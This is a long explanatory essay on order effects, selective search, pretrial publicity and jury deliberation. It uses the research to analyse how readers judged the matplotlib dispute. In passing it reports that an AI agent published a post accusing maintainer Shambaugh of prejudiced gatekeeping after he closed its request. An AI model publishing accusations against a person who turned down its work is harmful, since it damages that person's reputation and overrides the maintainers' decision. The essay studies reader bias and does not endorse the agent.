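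People who assess testimony for a living have no agreed order for reading it. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would approach a fictional case of child sexual abuse. About a third would begin with the transcript of the child's interview and then watch the recording, and nearly as many would do the reverse. Both groups, 35 people in all, would leave the suspect's statement until last. Only three people would start with it. The survey didn't test whether the order affects the conclusion, but if recency applied, reading the suspect's statement last would help the suspect.

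### Details that wipe out earlier evidence

Real accounts of a dispute also contain many details that support neither side. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) found that such details can make people discard evidence they have already gathered.

In a laboratory experiment with 379 people, one group read a story about thefts in a small town, with two suspects, and received ten clues one at a time. After each clue, they estimated the probability that each suspect was guilty, and they earned more for accurate answers. They knew that each clue had a 45% chance of naming the real thief, a 30% chance of naming the other suspect, and a 25% chance of naming neither. A clue that named neither suspect was equally likely whoever was guilty, so it gave them no reason to change their estimates.

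They changed it anyway about three-quarters of the time, often to exactly 0.5, as if they had learned nothing so far. A second group read the same story but got a message that there was no new information instead of an irrelevant clue. They hardly ever went back to 0.5. A third group did an equivalent task with coloured balls and fell in between. About 37% of the people who read the story with irrelevant clues fitted a rule of regularly going back to 0.5, compared with 22% for the coloured balls and 9% for the explicit messages.

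An irrelevant detail can undo a good deal of evidence if it sends a reader back to 50%. Suppose three clues have named one suspect and none has named the other. Each clue multiplies the odds by 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, so the probability that this suspect is the thief should be about 77%. A fourth clue would raise it to about 84%. Someone who reads an irrelevant detail before the fourth clue and goes back to 50% will only reach 60%. Participants' later estimates were closer to those expected after a fresh start at 50% than to those expected if they had returned to their earlier belief. Forgetting is not a good explanation, because the researchers reminded participants of all the earlier clues in every round.

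Albertazzi and colleagues did not test the order of two parties' accounts, but their result suggests another way that order could matter. If a detail that favours neither side makes readers start again from 0.5, only what they read after it will influence their belief, which would favour the party who comes last. Someone with a weak case could also delay readers in reaching a conclusion by adding true but irrelevant details. In simulations based on the experiment, people who wanted to be 95% sure needed a median of 74 clues when some were irrelevant details, and 42 when explicit messages replaced those details.

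### A quick reaction or the whole thread

In the recent studies, changing the order shifted the average judgment by between about 3 and 21 points out of 100. In the school experiment, the gap between people who read only one side and people who read only the other was 65 points. The comparison is rough, because the 65 points is a difference in how many people chose a merger, while most of the other figures are differences in average ratings. Still, never seeing the other side seems to matter far more than seeing it second. The direction of an order effect is hard to predict. Recency is fairly dependable when people revise a private judgment after each piece of conflicting evidence. Primacy is common when people make a single judgment at the end of a list of words or numbers, but the evidence for it is much weaker with long, complicated material.

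A reader might open the agent's post, quickly decide that Shambaugh was a prejudiced gatekeeper, and then read the GitHub thread. The belief-adjustment model predicts that the explanation about keeping the task for beginners would sway this reader especially strongly. They might well end up more sympathetic to Shambaugh than someone who read the two pages in the opposite order. Another reader might go through the whole thread, including the linked post, before forming any opinion. The order should matter less to them, and if it does matter, whatever they read first could have more influence.

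The quick reader's advantage depends on keeping the reaction private. If they had posted an angry comment under their own name before opening the thread, the 1957 experiment on published opinions suggests that Shambaugh's explanation would have moved them less. They may also have felt finished with the dispute after commenting, and might never have opened the thread.

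## What happens when the two sides arrive days apart?

People often read the two sides of a dispute on different days. Shambaugh published his account a day after the agent's accusation, and the operator came forward several days later. In the vaporizer experiment, a week's gap between the two sides helped the second one, at least when people gave their judgment immediately afterward. Political scientists have since tested similar gaps using news articles about public policy, and usually found that the later side won. In one experiment, however, the earlier side won when people could choose what to read in the meantime.

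Most of these experiments compare *frames*, which are presentations that stress some considerations about an issue over others. For example, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) asked people whether they would let a hate group hold a public rally. People who had just read an editorial about free speech were more tolerant of the group than people who had read one about risks to public safety. The editorials didn't have to contradict each other, since a rally can be both an exercise of free speech and a danger. The two sides of a personal dispute usually do contradict each other, so these experiments are only a partial guide to such disputes.

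### The latest article usually wins

Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran two experiments for *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). One was about the Patriot Act, the American security law passed after the attacks of September 2001, and the other was about limits on urban sprawl. They randomly assigned people to read an argument for or against the policy. Days or weeks later, the same people read another argument, often from the opposite side. For instance, some first read that limits on sprawl would preserve open space, and later read that the limits would raise housing costs.

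The opposing arguments cancelled out when people read them together, but when the arguments came at different times, most people followed the later one. Those who had first read about open space opposed the limits after reading about housing costs. Chong and Druckman's explanation was that people recall an earlier argument less easily as time passes, so it does little to counter a new one.

Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) note in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* that this recency effect was weaker for the Patriot Act, and that people who had formed a particularly strong opinion when they read the first argument mostly kept it. One likely reason is that people who make up their minds as they read can remember their conclusion after they have forgotten the arguments, while others have to form one later from whatever they remember, which will mostly be the latest article. Chong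 and Druckman found in *Counter-Framing Effects* that the best way to answer an opponent depends on the audience. People with a motive to form strong opinions tended to defend the position they had taken from the first frame.

Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, varied the gap between a first article and a follow-up in an experiment with 1,324 members of a national survey panel. Everyone first read an article that described Bulgaria and Romania, which had joined the European Union in 2007, as either an opportunity for the EU market or a risk to it. Each person returned once, after 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks. Some then read an article with the opposite message, some read one with the same message, and some read nothing further.

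People who read about the risks first and the opportunities second moved towards the second article after every delay, even 15 minutes. In the other order, the shift was statistically significant only after one or two weeks. This might mean a good first impression resists bad news for a day or so. But the groups were small, with 21 to 41 people in those that showed a significant shift, and opinions moved towards the later article in every group. The effect at short delays may have been too small to detect.

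Reading the same message twice did not reliably strengthen its effect. People who knew more about politics were less likely to follow the latest article, but only when the gap between articles was 15 minutes or a day.

Lecheler and de Vreese also checked what participants had read between the two sessions. Only 6% had come across any news about the subject, and the national newspapers had printed almost nothing on it. That makes the experiment easier to interpret, but it also means that no other coverage supported the first article during the gap. A reader who becomes interested in a dispute online can usually find more about it within seconds.

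### When readers choose what to read in between

Druckman and colleagues designed their experiment to fill that gap. They recruited 547 people, both students at Northwestern University and older people from the surrounding area, for four weekly sessions. The experiment ran from November 2010 to February 2011, less than a year after Congress passed a major health insurance reform. Participants thought the study was about news coverage.

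In the first session, some participants read two articles in favour of universal government health insurance, which stressed that poorer Americans and minorities get worse care. Others read two articles against it, which stressed the cost. In the last session, each group read two articles making the opposite case. In an earlier test, 54 people rated the two arguments about equally effective.

The groups also differed in what they read during the second and third sessions:

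- Some had to click through eight articles on subjects such as 3-D films and college football.
- Some had to read four more articles making the case they had already read, along with four unrelated ones.
- Some had 15 minutes with a web page of 35 articles and could read as many or as few as they liked. Four made the case they had already read, four made the opposite case, six discussed health care in other terms, and the rest were about other subjects. The headlines made each article's topic and slant clear.

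Participants rated their opinion in the first and last sessions on a scale from 1 (individuals and private insurance should pay) to 7 (a government plan should cover everyone).

| Reading in the two middle sessions | Side read first | Opinion after the first side | Opinion after the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | For universal insurance | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| Nothing relevant | Against | 3.75 | 5.35 |
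| The first side's case again | For universal insurance | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| The first side's case again | Against | 3.50 | 3.82 |
| Free choice of articles | For universal insurance | 5.56 | 5.19 |
| Free choice of articles | Against | 3.74 | 3.95 |

People who had nothing relevant to read in between switched sides, as in Chong and Druckman's experiments. People who chose their own articles mostly kept the opinion they had formed in the first session, much like those who had to read the same case repeatedly. Another group read both sides in the first session and nothing relevant afterwards, and their average opinion barely moved, from 4.88 to 4.98. Their averages were almost the same as those of people who read nothing about health care (4.90 and 4.95).

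The final opinions give a rough measure of how much the starting point mattered. When people had nothing relevant to read between the two sides, those who started with the case for universal insurance finished 0.88 points less supportive of it than those who started with the case against. When they could choose articles freely in between, those who started with the case for it finished 1.24 points more supportive. The first gap reflects order alone, while the second also reflects the different articles the two groups chose in the middle sessions.

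The first articles were about health care, but they also moved opinions on immigration and taxes, which followed much the same pattern over the four sessions. By analogy, an accusation against one maintainer might influence what readers think about AI-written code in general, and that opinion might last as long as their view of him.

### How the first side kept its lead

Druckman and colleagues had predicted these results from research on *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. In their explanation, the first articles shape a reader's opinion, and the reader then picks further articles that agree with it. Reading those articles makes the reader more certain, and the opposing case seems weak when it arrives.

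In each of the two middle sessions, people who had started with the case for universal insurance opened, on average, about one more article for it than against it (1.09 and 0.95). Those who had started with the case against it opened more articles against it than for it, by 0.70 and 0.84. People who had started with both sides, or with neither, opened almost equal numbers for and against. The researchers had randomly assigned what each person read first, so the first articles must have caused this difference in what people chose.

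One extra article per session is not much, given that participants opened more than eight each time, mostly about other things. On the paper's averages, people who had started with one side opened 1.6 to 1.8 articles per session that argued either of the two main cases, and about three in four of those articles agreed with what they had read first. Many of these people therefore were not avoiding the other side completely.

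Certainty rose as predicted. Among people with a free choice of articles, it went from 3.34 to 4.44 for those who had started with the case for universal insurance, and from 3.30 to 4.15 for those who had started with the case against. It hardly changed among people who had read nothing relevant in between. (The paper describes the certainty scale as having five points in one place and seven in another.)

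But certainty also rose, from 3.42 to 4.10, among people who started with both sides and then chose articles evenly from both. Agreement between the articles can't explain that. Reading more about health care may have made people surer of their opinion whether or not the articles supported it. This is hard to reconcile with the school experiment, in which people became slightly less confident after reading the other side, although that experiment took a single sitting and the health care experiment took three weeks.

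There is also good evidence that people dismissed the opposing case. When everyone rated how effective the last two articles were, people who had chosen their own reading rated the opposing case at least half a standard deviation lower than people who had read nothing relevant in between. People who had started with one side and then chosen their own articles were also less likely to leave an email address to receive more information about health plans, as were people who felt more certain.

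The connection between the articles people chose and their final opinions is much weaker. After the researchers accounted for people's opinions in the first session, the balance of articles opened in the third session only barely predicted final opinions, and the balance in the second session did not predict them directly. The researchers also could not establish that certainty caused the resistance, because they had not varied certainty separately from everything else.

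The experiment also lacked a comparison group that started with one side and then had to read equal numbers of articles from both. If that group had also kept its first opinion, thinking about the subject every week would be enough to preserve an opinion, and the slant in people's choices would matter less. If the group had moved to the middle or followed the latest side, the slant would matter a great deal. The experiment shows that the first side kept its lead when people could choose their reading, and that their choices leaned towards it, but it doesn't show how much of the lead came from those choices.

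### Who would go looking

The sample was small for such a complicated design, with 38 to 62 people in each group. All participants were students or local people, and 68% were Democrats. The result was also clearer for the case against universal insurance than for the case in favor. People who started with the case against and chose their own reading finished a point below those who had read nothing about health care. People who started with the case in favor finished at 5.19, not significantly above the 4.95 of those who had read nothing. Their support had not fallen significantly since the first session either, so it is unclear how much of the first side's effect survived.

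The choice of issue may matter more than any of this. Many Americans already had opinions about health insurance. Druckman and colleagues suspected that a less prominent issue would have produced different results, because people with weaker opinions search less selectively, if they search at all. They pointed to a field experiment by Gerber and colleagues on the 2006 election for governor of Texas, in which television advertisements moved voters immediately but the effect soon faded. The year-long campaign was just starting, and few voters had much reason to look for more information.

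Most people who came across the matplotlib story had no stake in it. If this reasoning is right, many of them would have read the agent's accusation, looked no further, and sided with Shambaugh if they saw his account a few days later. People who already cared about AI-written code were more likely to spend those days reading about the dispute, so they could have made up their minds before they saw his explanation. The researchers made sure that everyone in the experiment eventually read the other side, but some readers of the matplotlib story would never have seen Shambaugh's.

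A small study of a real election suggests that steering also happens outside the laboratory. In May 2010, one of the researchers showed each of 48 Illinois voters a version of a congressional candidate's website, either Democrat Jan Schakowsky's or Republican Joel Pollak's. Five months later, the voters reported which candidates they had looked up since.

| Website shown in May | Later looked up Schakowsky | Later looked up Pollak |
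|---|---|---|
| Schakowsky's | 57% | 9% |
| Pollak's | 24% | 68% |

Voters who had looked up the candidate whose site they had seen also changed their voting intention less, by an average of 0.87 points compared with 1.5 for the others. But the voters chose whether to look anyone up. Those who did may have had firmer opinions to begin with, and the extra reading may not be what kept their opinions stable.

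### Search terms that contain an opinion

Participants in the health insurance experiment picked articles from a list, but people online often have to type a search first. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied how search terms affect beliefs. Across 21 studies with 9,906 people, they found that people's existing beliefs influence the terms they choose. Search engines look for the pages most relevant to the search terms, so a slanted search tends to bring up slanted results. Leung and Urminsky called this combination the *narrow search effect*.

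In one study, 768 people gave their opinion on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose rated which way each term leaned. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, depending on the topic, so most people searched fairly neutrally. The correlation between people's beliefs and the slant of their terms was weak, between 0.13 and 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In another study, in which people chose a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

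Few people seem to choose search terms in order to confirm what they believe. Only 8% of those in the food study said they had, and the correlation was almost as strong when they were excluded. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them may type "coffee health risks" because that is what they are wondering about. This differs from motivated reasoning, in which people want a particular answer, and it should be easier to correct.

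To measure the effect on beliefs, Leung and Urminsky had some people search Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' opinions afterwards were very different. The same happened with the other five topics, though the difference for crime rates was fairly small. When the researchers showed people identical results for differently slanted searches about caffeine, opinions did not differ. This suggests that the pages people found, not the wording of the search, had changed their minds.

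These assigned searches were more slanted than most of the ones people think of themselves. A study of 751 people came closer to normal searching. Participants rated the health effects of caffeine and wrote their own search terms. Half then used those terms, and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own terms, each extra point in the rating before the search was associated with an extra 0.64 points afterwards. With the broad search, the figure was 0.55. Existing beliefs therefore still had a lot of influence when people searched broadly, though slightly less than when they used their own terms.

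Changing search results can shift opinions even when people choose their own searches. In a study about age and thinking ability, 770 people typed their own searches into a search engine the researchers had built. Some saw the usual results, and others saw a mixture of positive and negative ones. The second group came away with a more positive view of how thinking changes with age (3.88 against 3.28) and found the results just as useful and relevant. The researchers got a similar difference with an AI chatbot when they instructed it to cover several viewpoints. These differences show that people took in the extra information, but not that their new opinions were more accurate.

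Getting people to broaden their own searches was harder. A second search made no detectable difference in a study of 130 people. The gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks fell by about half when people considered, before searching, how the opposite search might have changed their minds.

Leung and Urminsky studied beliefs that people already had, so they did not test whether reading one article changes what people search for next. It easily could have in the matplotlib case, because the two sides described the dispute in different words. The agent used "gatekeeping" in its title, and Shambaugh used "hit piece" in his. A reader who searched for either term along with Shambaugh's name would probably have found the page they had just read and others that used the same words. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader search results may have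 less effect on people with strong views.

### Readers who find the other side

Some people seek out information that contradicts their beliefs. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* compared two groups biased for or against a health claim with a neutral group. In one of the biased groups, people with good online health literacy viewed pages that conflicted with their beliefs more often than the neutral group did, while people with poor health literacy viewed them less often. Neither biased group changed its beliefs much during the search.

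Political topics may also make people look more selective than they usually are. Hart and colleagues combined the results of many earlier experiments in 2009 and found that people preferred agreeable information most strongly on political issues. But Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) gave people information about fictional candidates and found that enough unfavourable information could overcome even this preference.

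But looking further doesn't always leave people better informed. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports experiments in which people searched online to check whether news stories were true. In the first experiment, searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading story and 7.2 points more likely to believe a true one. A reader who searches for more about an accusation may likewise become more convinced of it, whether or not it is fair.

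*Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reported more encouraging results on misinformation about South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, the Korean minority in Japan. Searching online reduced false beliefs on average, even when the researchers told people to look for support for what they already thought. False beliefs fell most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to confirm it. But searching also made people feel more negative towards South Korea and Zainichi Koreans. Someone who looked into the agent's accusation could similarly learn why Shambaugh had closed the request and still end up liking him less.

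## Does a full hearing undo one-sided news read beforehand?

Jurors in a well-publicised case often know something about it before the trial. They may have read that the defendant has a criminal record, or that the police arrested the wrong person. Lawyers call this news *pretrial publicity*. Weeks or months later, the jurors hear evidence from both sides. Their situation is the closest parallel researchers have tested to that of a reader who starts with a one-sided account of a dispute and then goes through the full record, although jurors, unlike most readers, have to hear both sides.

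A master's thesis at Purdue University, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, combined 98 measured effects of pretrial news. News against a defendant generally made people more inclined to think the defendant guilty, and favourable news made them less inclined to. The size of the effect depended on many conditions, including the type of crime, whether the case was real, the time between the news and the verdict, and whether the verdict came from one juror or a whole jury. It also differed between published and unpublished research, so the published studies alone may give a wrong idea of its size. Because a single average would hide most of this variation, the individual experiments give a better sense of when the news matters.

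### News for one side and news for both

The psychologist Christine Ruva has run many of these experiments. In a typical one, reported in *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity* (Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough, 2011), mock jurors read news articles that were against a defendant, in the defendant's favour or about something else. A week later, they watched a videotaped murder trial. Both kinds of slanted news affected their verdicts, how credible they found the defendant, and how angry they felt.

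A trial of this kind may not give jurors a full hearing on everything they read beforehand. If the news reported an earlier arrest that nobody mentions in court, for example, the defence never answers it, and jurors who hold it against the defendant have heard only one side on that point. Some of the bias in these experiments may therefore come from claims that the trial left out.

Two later experiments tested what happens when the news itself covers both sides. Mock jurors read eight stories over 10 to 12 days and then watched a murder trial. Some read only stories against the defendant, some read only stories in the defendant's favour, and others read both kinds. Everyone who read both kinds read the same stories, either alternating between the two kinds or reading them in blocks.

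Ruva, Dickman and Mayes (2014), in *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, found that jurors who had read stories both for and against the defendant showed less bias in their verdicts, or none, regardless of which they read first. Their verdicts were closest to those of people who had read unrelated news. This fits the school experiment, where a second article had a similar effect. People who had read only stories against the defendant also made more mistakes about where they had learned damaging facts. Jurors who mistake a news report for testimony can't set it aside, even if they are willing to, because they think it was part of the evidence.

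The two experiments found different effects of order. In *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion*, Ruva, Mayes and colleagues (2012) asked people which side was ahead while they were still reading the news. Their answers showed a recency effect, but their verdicts after the trial showed a primacy effect. In the 2014 experiment, order made little difference to verdicts, and people who had read alternating stories showed a recency effect when they rated the defendant's guilt.

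The 2012 results on their own would fit the vaporizer experiment, which found recency only in an immediate judgment and primacy only after a delay. But the 2014 ratings, also collected after the trial, showed the opposite order effect. Since one laboratory got different results from nearly the same procedure, the effect of order is probably small or depends on something nobody has identified. The benefit of hearing both sides looks more dependable than the effect of order.

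Defendants don't always get a mix of favourable and unfavourable coverage. Bakhshay and Haney analysed news about death penalty cases and found it highly negative and sensational, according to Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*.

### Reading new evidence in the leader's favour

Jurors who start with a biased opinion may fail to correct it as they listen. One reason is *predecisional distortion*, in which people who have not yet decided interpret each new piece of evidence as favouring the side they think is ahead.

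Carlson and Russo tested this with students and with people waiting for jury service. *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (American Psychological Association, 2001) reports that everyone first watched a 20-minute video, made for real jurors in Wisconsin, that warned against reaching "hasty opinions or conclusions". They then read opening arguments and witness statements. After each item, they marked which party it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards, and how confident they were that it would win in the end.

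About 75% of the students and 85% of the 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse distorted the evidence to some degree. The prospective jurors distorted it about twice as much as the students. People also distorted the evidence more when they were more confident in the verdict they favored at the time. Carlson and Russo suspected that the prospective jurors arrived with firmer beliefs, and so were more confident early on.

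A small distortion can add up over a trial. Suppose one juror starts out 60% sure that a defendant is guilty and another is 40% sure, because they read different newspapers. Four witnesses then give evidence that favours neither side, so neither juror should become more or less sure. But each juror reads every witness as slightly helpful to the side they already favour, enough to multiply the odds for that side by 1.2. After four witnesses, the first juror's odds of guilt have risen from 1.5 to about 3.1, which is a probability of 76%. The second juror's probability has fallen to 24%. The gap between them has grown from 20 points to about 50, although they heard the same evidence.

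These numbers are invented, and the experiments probably encouraged distortion by asking people which side was ahead after every piece of evidence, which courts don't ask jurors to do. Still, Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004), in *Understanding pretrial publicity*, found the same kind of distortion after slanted news. In their mock trial with 116 students, those who had first read negative news about the defendant convicted more often than those who hadn't, and distorted the testimony more, in the prosecution's favour. Statistically, the distortion accounted for the link between the news and the verdicts, but this doesn't prove that it caused the verdicts. The researchers varied only the news, and people who had already privately decided that the defendant was guilty would also have rated the testimony in the prosecution's favour.

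### Building a story from the evidence

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed in their *story model* that jurors turn the evidence into a story about what happened, rather than adding up separate items, and then choose the verdict that fits the story. Hastie and Pennington (1996) explain in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that jurors need a story because witnesses describe events out of order and leave gaps, and one witness's testimony may make sense only beside another's. A story puts the events in sequence and connects them through people's motives and goals. Jurors fill the gaps from what they know about the world and about how stories usually go.

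In the model, jurors accept a story if it has good *coverage* (it accounts for most of the evidence) and good *coherence*. A coherent story has no contradictions, matches what the juror believes usually happens, and has no important parts missing. Jurors' confidence also depends on *uniqueness*. If another story explains the evidence equally well, they should be less sure of the one they choose.

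Interviews supported the first part of this account. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) reports that jurors who chose different verdicts had told different stories about the same case, but did not differ systematically in how they understood the law. In a memory test, people were also more likely to say they recognised sentences from the story behind their own verdict, including sentences they had never heard. But jurors might have chosen a verdict first and made up a story to justify it.

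To find out whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial. It had 50 statements for the prosecution, which argued for first-degree murder, followed by 50 for the defence, which argued for self-defence. Everyone heard the same statements, but for each side, some students heard them in *story order*, the order in which the events had happened, and others in *witness order*, the order in which witnesses had given them at the trial. The table shows the percentage of students who voted guilty.

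| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's statements in story order raised the guilty vote by 28 points when the defence's were also in story order, and by 15 when they weren't. Doing the same for the defence lowered the guilty vote by 19 points when the prosecution's statements were in story order, and by 32 when they weren't. Each group had only about 32 people, so each percentage could be off by about 17 points. But story order helped both sides, even though it added no facts.

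Students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, which Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted. They took this as a sign that the strength of the competing story matters. That may be true, but their model implies that a coherent competing story should make people less confident. People may feel surer when they have understood both sides.

The story model suggests that pretrial news has the most effect when it tells people what happened. Ruva and Coy (2020), for example, used a case in which prosecutors accused a babysitter, Debra Cummings, of killing a nine-month-old boy in her care. She said he had fallen off a couch while she was making his lunch. Some mock jurors read articles that mentioned the death of another child in her care. Others read articles about the criminal past of the boy's parents and their lack of concern about his injuries. The articles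 about the parents damaged the credibility of the prosecution's witnesses, but they also gave jurors a different culprit and therefore a complete alternative story.

Likewise, a reader who accepts the agent's claim that Shambaugh was guarding his territory can interpret later details to fit it. That reader could see his long, careful description of the speed-up as possessive, while someone who knows he wrote it for beginners could find it generous.

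### What happens when jurors talk to each other

Courts often assume that jurors correct each other's biases when they deliberate. Ruva and Coy tested this with 495 students on 96 juries, in a study described in Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*. The students read their articles and came to the laboratory a week later. There they watched a 21-minute version of the Cummings trial, gave their own verdicts, and then deliberated in groups of four to six. On some juries, all the jurors had read the same kind of news, or none had read any. On others, about half had read one kind and the rest had read the other kind or none.

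Every jury whose members had all read articles against the prosecution acquitted the defendant, Cummings, according to the University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors' Ability to Prove Guilt*. Only six of the 16 juries that had read articles against her (38%) convicted her. The university concluded that news coverage is more likely to push jurors towards acquittal than towards conviction.

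That is too broad a conclusion from one case, and the 38% means little without a comparison with juries that had read no news. Ruva and Coy found signs of bias only in the verdicts of juries that had all read the articles against the prosecution. But a comparison between groups of 16 can miss real differences, since even six convictions in one group and two in another could easily be chance. The evidence against Cummings may also have been weak, since a real retrial in 1994 ended in her acquittal.

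After deliberating, people who had read against the prosecution were even less likely to vote guilty in their individual verdicts if everyone on their jury had read the same thing. When they deliberated with people who had read no news, those people took on some of their bias. Jurors who had read against Cummings also became less likely to vote guilty after deliberating, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those of jurors who had read no news. Ruva and Coy think this happened because jurors remind each other to protect the defendant and to convict only if they have no reasonable doubt.

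However, these jurors did not necessarily think better of her. Those on juries where everyone had read the articles against her gave more biased ratings of her credibility than those on mixed juries. A fair verdict can protect a defendant from prison even if the jurors distrust her, but online disputes usually have no verdict, so what people think of the person may be all that matters.

Bias has not always spread in the same direction. In another experiment, which Ruva described in USF Sarasota-Manatee's *Bias by design*, jurors who had read nothing about the case took on the bias of fellow jurors who had read news against the defendant. Palo Alto University's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* summarises an experiment by Ruva and Guenther in which deliberation also passed bias to people who had not read the news.

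Recordings of mock juries suggest why deliberating doesn't reliably help. *Behind closed doors* (2011) analysed 30 mock juries and found that jurors who had read negative news were more likely than others to discuss ambiguous facts in ways that supported the prosecution, and rarely in ways that supported the defence. Other jurors would hear a slanted reading of the evidence, with no sign that it came from a newspaper. *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation* found that the make-up of the jury affected how often jurors brought up the news, but not how often others corrected them or whether the correction worked.

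Warning people about bias in general didn't work either. A federal court district in Washington state made an educational video to reduce jurors' implicit biases, the ones they don't notice in themselves. In *Trial by Tabloid*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2022) had 330 students read either news about a murder case or unrelated articles. About nine days later, the students saw the trial, some of them after watching the video. Those who had read about the case were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce this bias.

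The court did not make the video to counter news coverage, so a more specific warning might work better. But most of Carlson and Russo's participants distorted the evidence even after watching a video that told them directly not to jump to conclusions. That experiment had no comparison group that skipped the video, so the video may have helped a little.

### Does the effect survive in real trials?

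Judges have been reluctant to rely on this research. When lawyers wanted to move the trial of Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, the judge trusted his own experience more than findings from "largely simulated trials". In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, Jon Bruschke, a communication researcher at the university, argues that the experiments exaggerate the effect.

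Bruschke points out that real trials often start six months to two years after the arraignment, when the court formally presents the charges, while participants in experiments wait only days or weeks. He cites a 2002 study by Neil Vidmar in which people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times. Two weeks later, only one participant could recall the name. Bruschke also argues that a trial makes people concentrate so closely on the evidence that it overrides what they read earlier.

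For *Relationship between pretrial publicity and trial outcomes* (1999), Bruschke and Loges examined all federal murder trials over three years. Conviction rates were the same in cases with a lot of publicity and cases with none, but higher in cases with a little. A later study of murder and bank robbery cases in three cities gave similar results. Publicity did seem to affect sentencing, since convicted defendants whose cases got more coverage received longer sentences.

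Real verdicts avoid artificial laboratory conditions, but nobody assigned publicity to these cases at random. Heavily covered trials may attract better lawyers and more careful jury selection. Suppose the news raises the chance of conviction by ten percentage points and a better defence lowers it by ten. Heavily and lightly covered cases would then have equal conviction rates, even though the news had biased the jurors. Bruschke himself says that publicity may bring defendants more resources. If some coverage favoured the defence, it could also have cancelled out the effect of hostile coverage.

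Forgetting one-sided news does not necessarily undo its effect either. People can forget a drug dealer's name and keep their opinion of him, and they would hear the name again in court. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, cite research by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll in which factual news lost influence over time but emotional news seemed to keep it.

Daftary-Kapur and Penrod answered the objections about realism with a *shadow jury*, a group of people who follow a real trial and give their own verdicts. They chose the New York trial of three police officers over the death of Sean Bell, after police fired 50 shots at his car. Some news coverage had favored the prosecution and some the officers. Over ten weeks, the researchers attended the trial and presented summaries of the evidence in six online sessions of about 30 minutes each.

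*Examining Pretrial Publicity in a Shadow Jury Paradigm* (Daftary Kapur, Penrod and colleagues, 2014) reports on 156 shadow jurors in Boston, most of whom knew nothing about the case against the officers. (The published breakdown of this sample by sex adds up to 174 people, not 156.) Two weeks before the trial, the researchers gave each juror five or ten newspaper articles slanted towards either the prosecution or the defence. After following the whole trial, 62.8% of those who had read pro-prosecution articles found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40% of those who had read pro-defence articles. This gap of 23 points remained despite about three hours of evidence from both sides and repeated instructions to avoid other coverage. People who read more articles also tended to be more biased.

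The other 115 shadow jurors lived in New York, where the news had begun about 14 months earlier. Of those classified as biased towards the prosecution, 72.4% voted guilty, compared with 40.6% of those classified as biased towards the defence. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod took this as evidence that a long delay doesn't protect defendants. But the researchers hadn't assigned the New Yorkers their news. In a reply published with the article, the trial consultant Ken Broda-Bahm warned that sceptics could say the result shows only that people who started out biased stayed biased. Someone who distrusted the police before Bell's death would probably have been classified as biased towards the prosecution whatever the newspapers wrote.

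The Boston result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a trial's evidence reliably overrides the news. It is weaker evidence about delay, because these jurors gave their verdicts about three months after reading the articles, a much shorter gap than in many real cases. It also doesn't show which articles had more effect, since both groups being compared had read slanted ones. Bruschke's conclusion that publicity matters only sometimes is easier to defend than his claim that its effect is weak.

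### How an online reader differs from a juror

Jurors have to hear the other side, and all the Boston jurors sat through the same evidence before anyone counted their votes. Someone who reads the agent's accusation can close the page without ever opening the GitHub thread. The 65-point gap between people who each read only one side in the school experiment is a better comparison for that reader.

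Courts also require jurors to acquit if the evidence doesn't prove guilt, and this rule seems to have made Ruva and Coy's jurors more lenient when they deliberated. Nobody tells people in a comment thread to presume that a maintainer acted in good faith. If most of them came from the same link, they may resemble a jury whose members have all read the same news, though commenters can leave and don't have to agree.

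On the other hand, a reader who looks further may get a better answer to the accusation than a juror would. Lawyers and witnesses respond to the case in court, and may never mention what a newspaper said about the defendant. Shambaugh could quote the agent's claims and reply to them directly. Readers can also go from the accusation to the thread in seconds, while jurors may have months to forget where they learned something. If readers study both carefully, the remaining bias could be smaller than in the jury experiments, although no experiment has compared the two.

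## Does a correction restore the reputation of a person falsely accused?

The first account of a dispute sometimes contains a false claim that somebody later withdraws or disproves. The claim often still affects readers' reasoning and opinions after the correction, even if they accept it. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

In 2013, the FBI questioned a Saudi man about the Boston Marathon bombing and cleared him within 24 hours, but many social media users went on claiming that he was responsible. Some may never have heard that the FBI had cleared him, and others may not have believed it. Either would be easy to confuse with the continued influence effect. In experiments on that effect, everyone sees the correction, so missing it can't explain any remaining effect.

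### The warehouse fire

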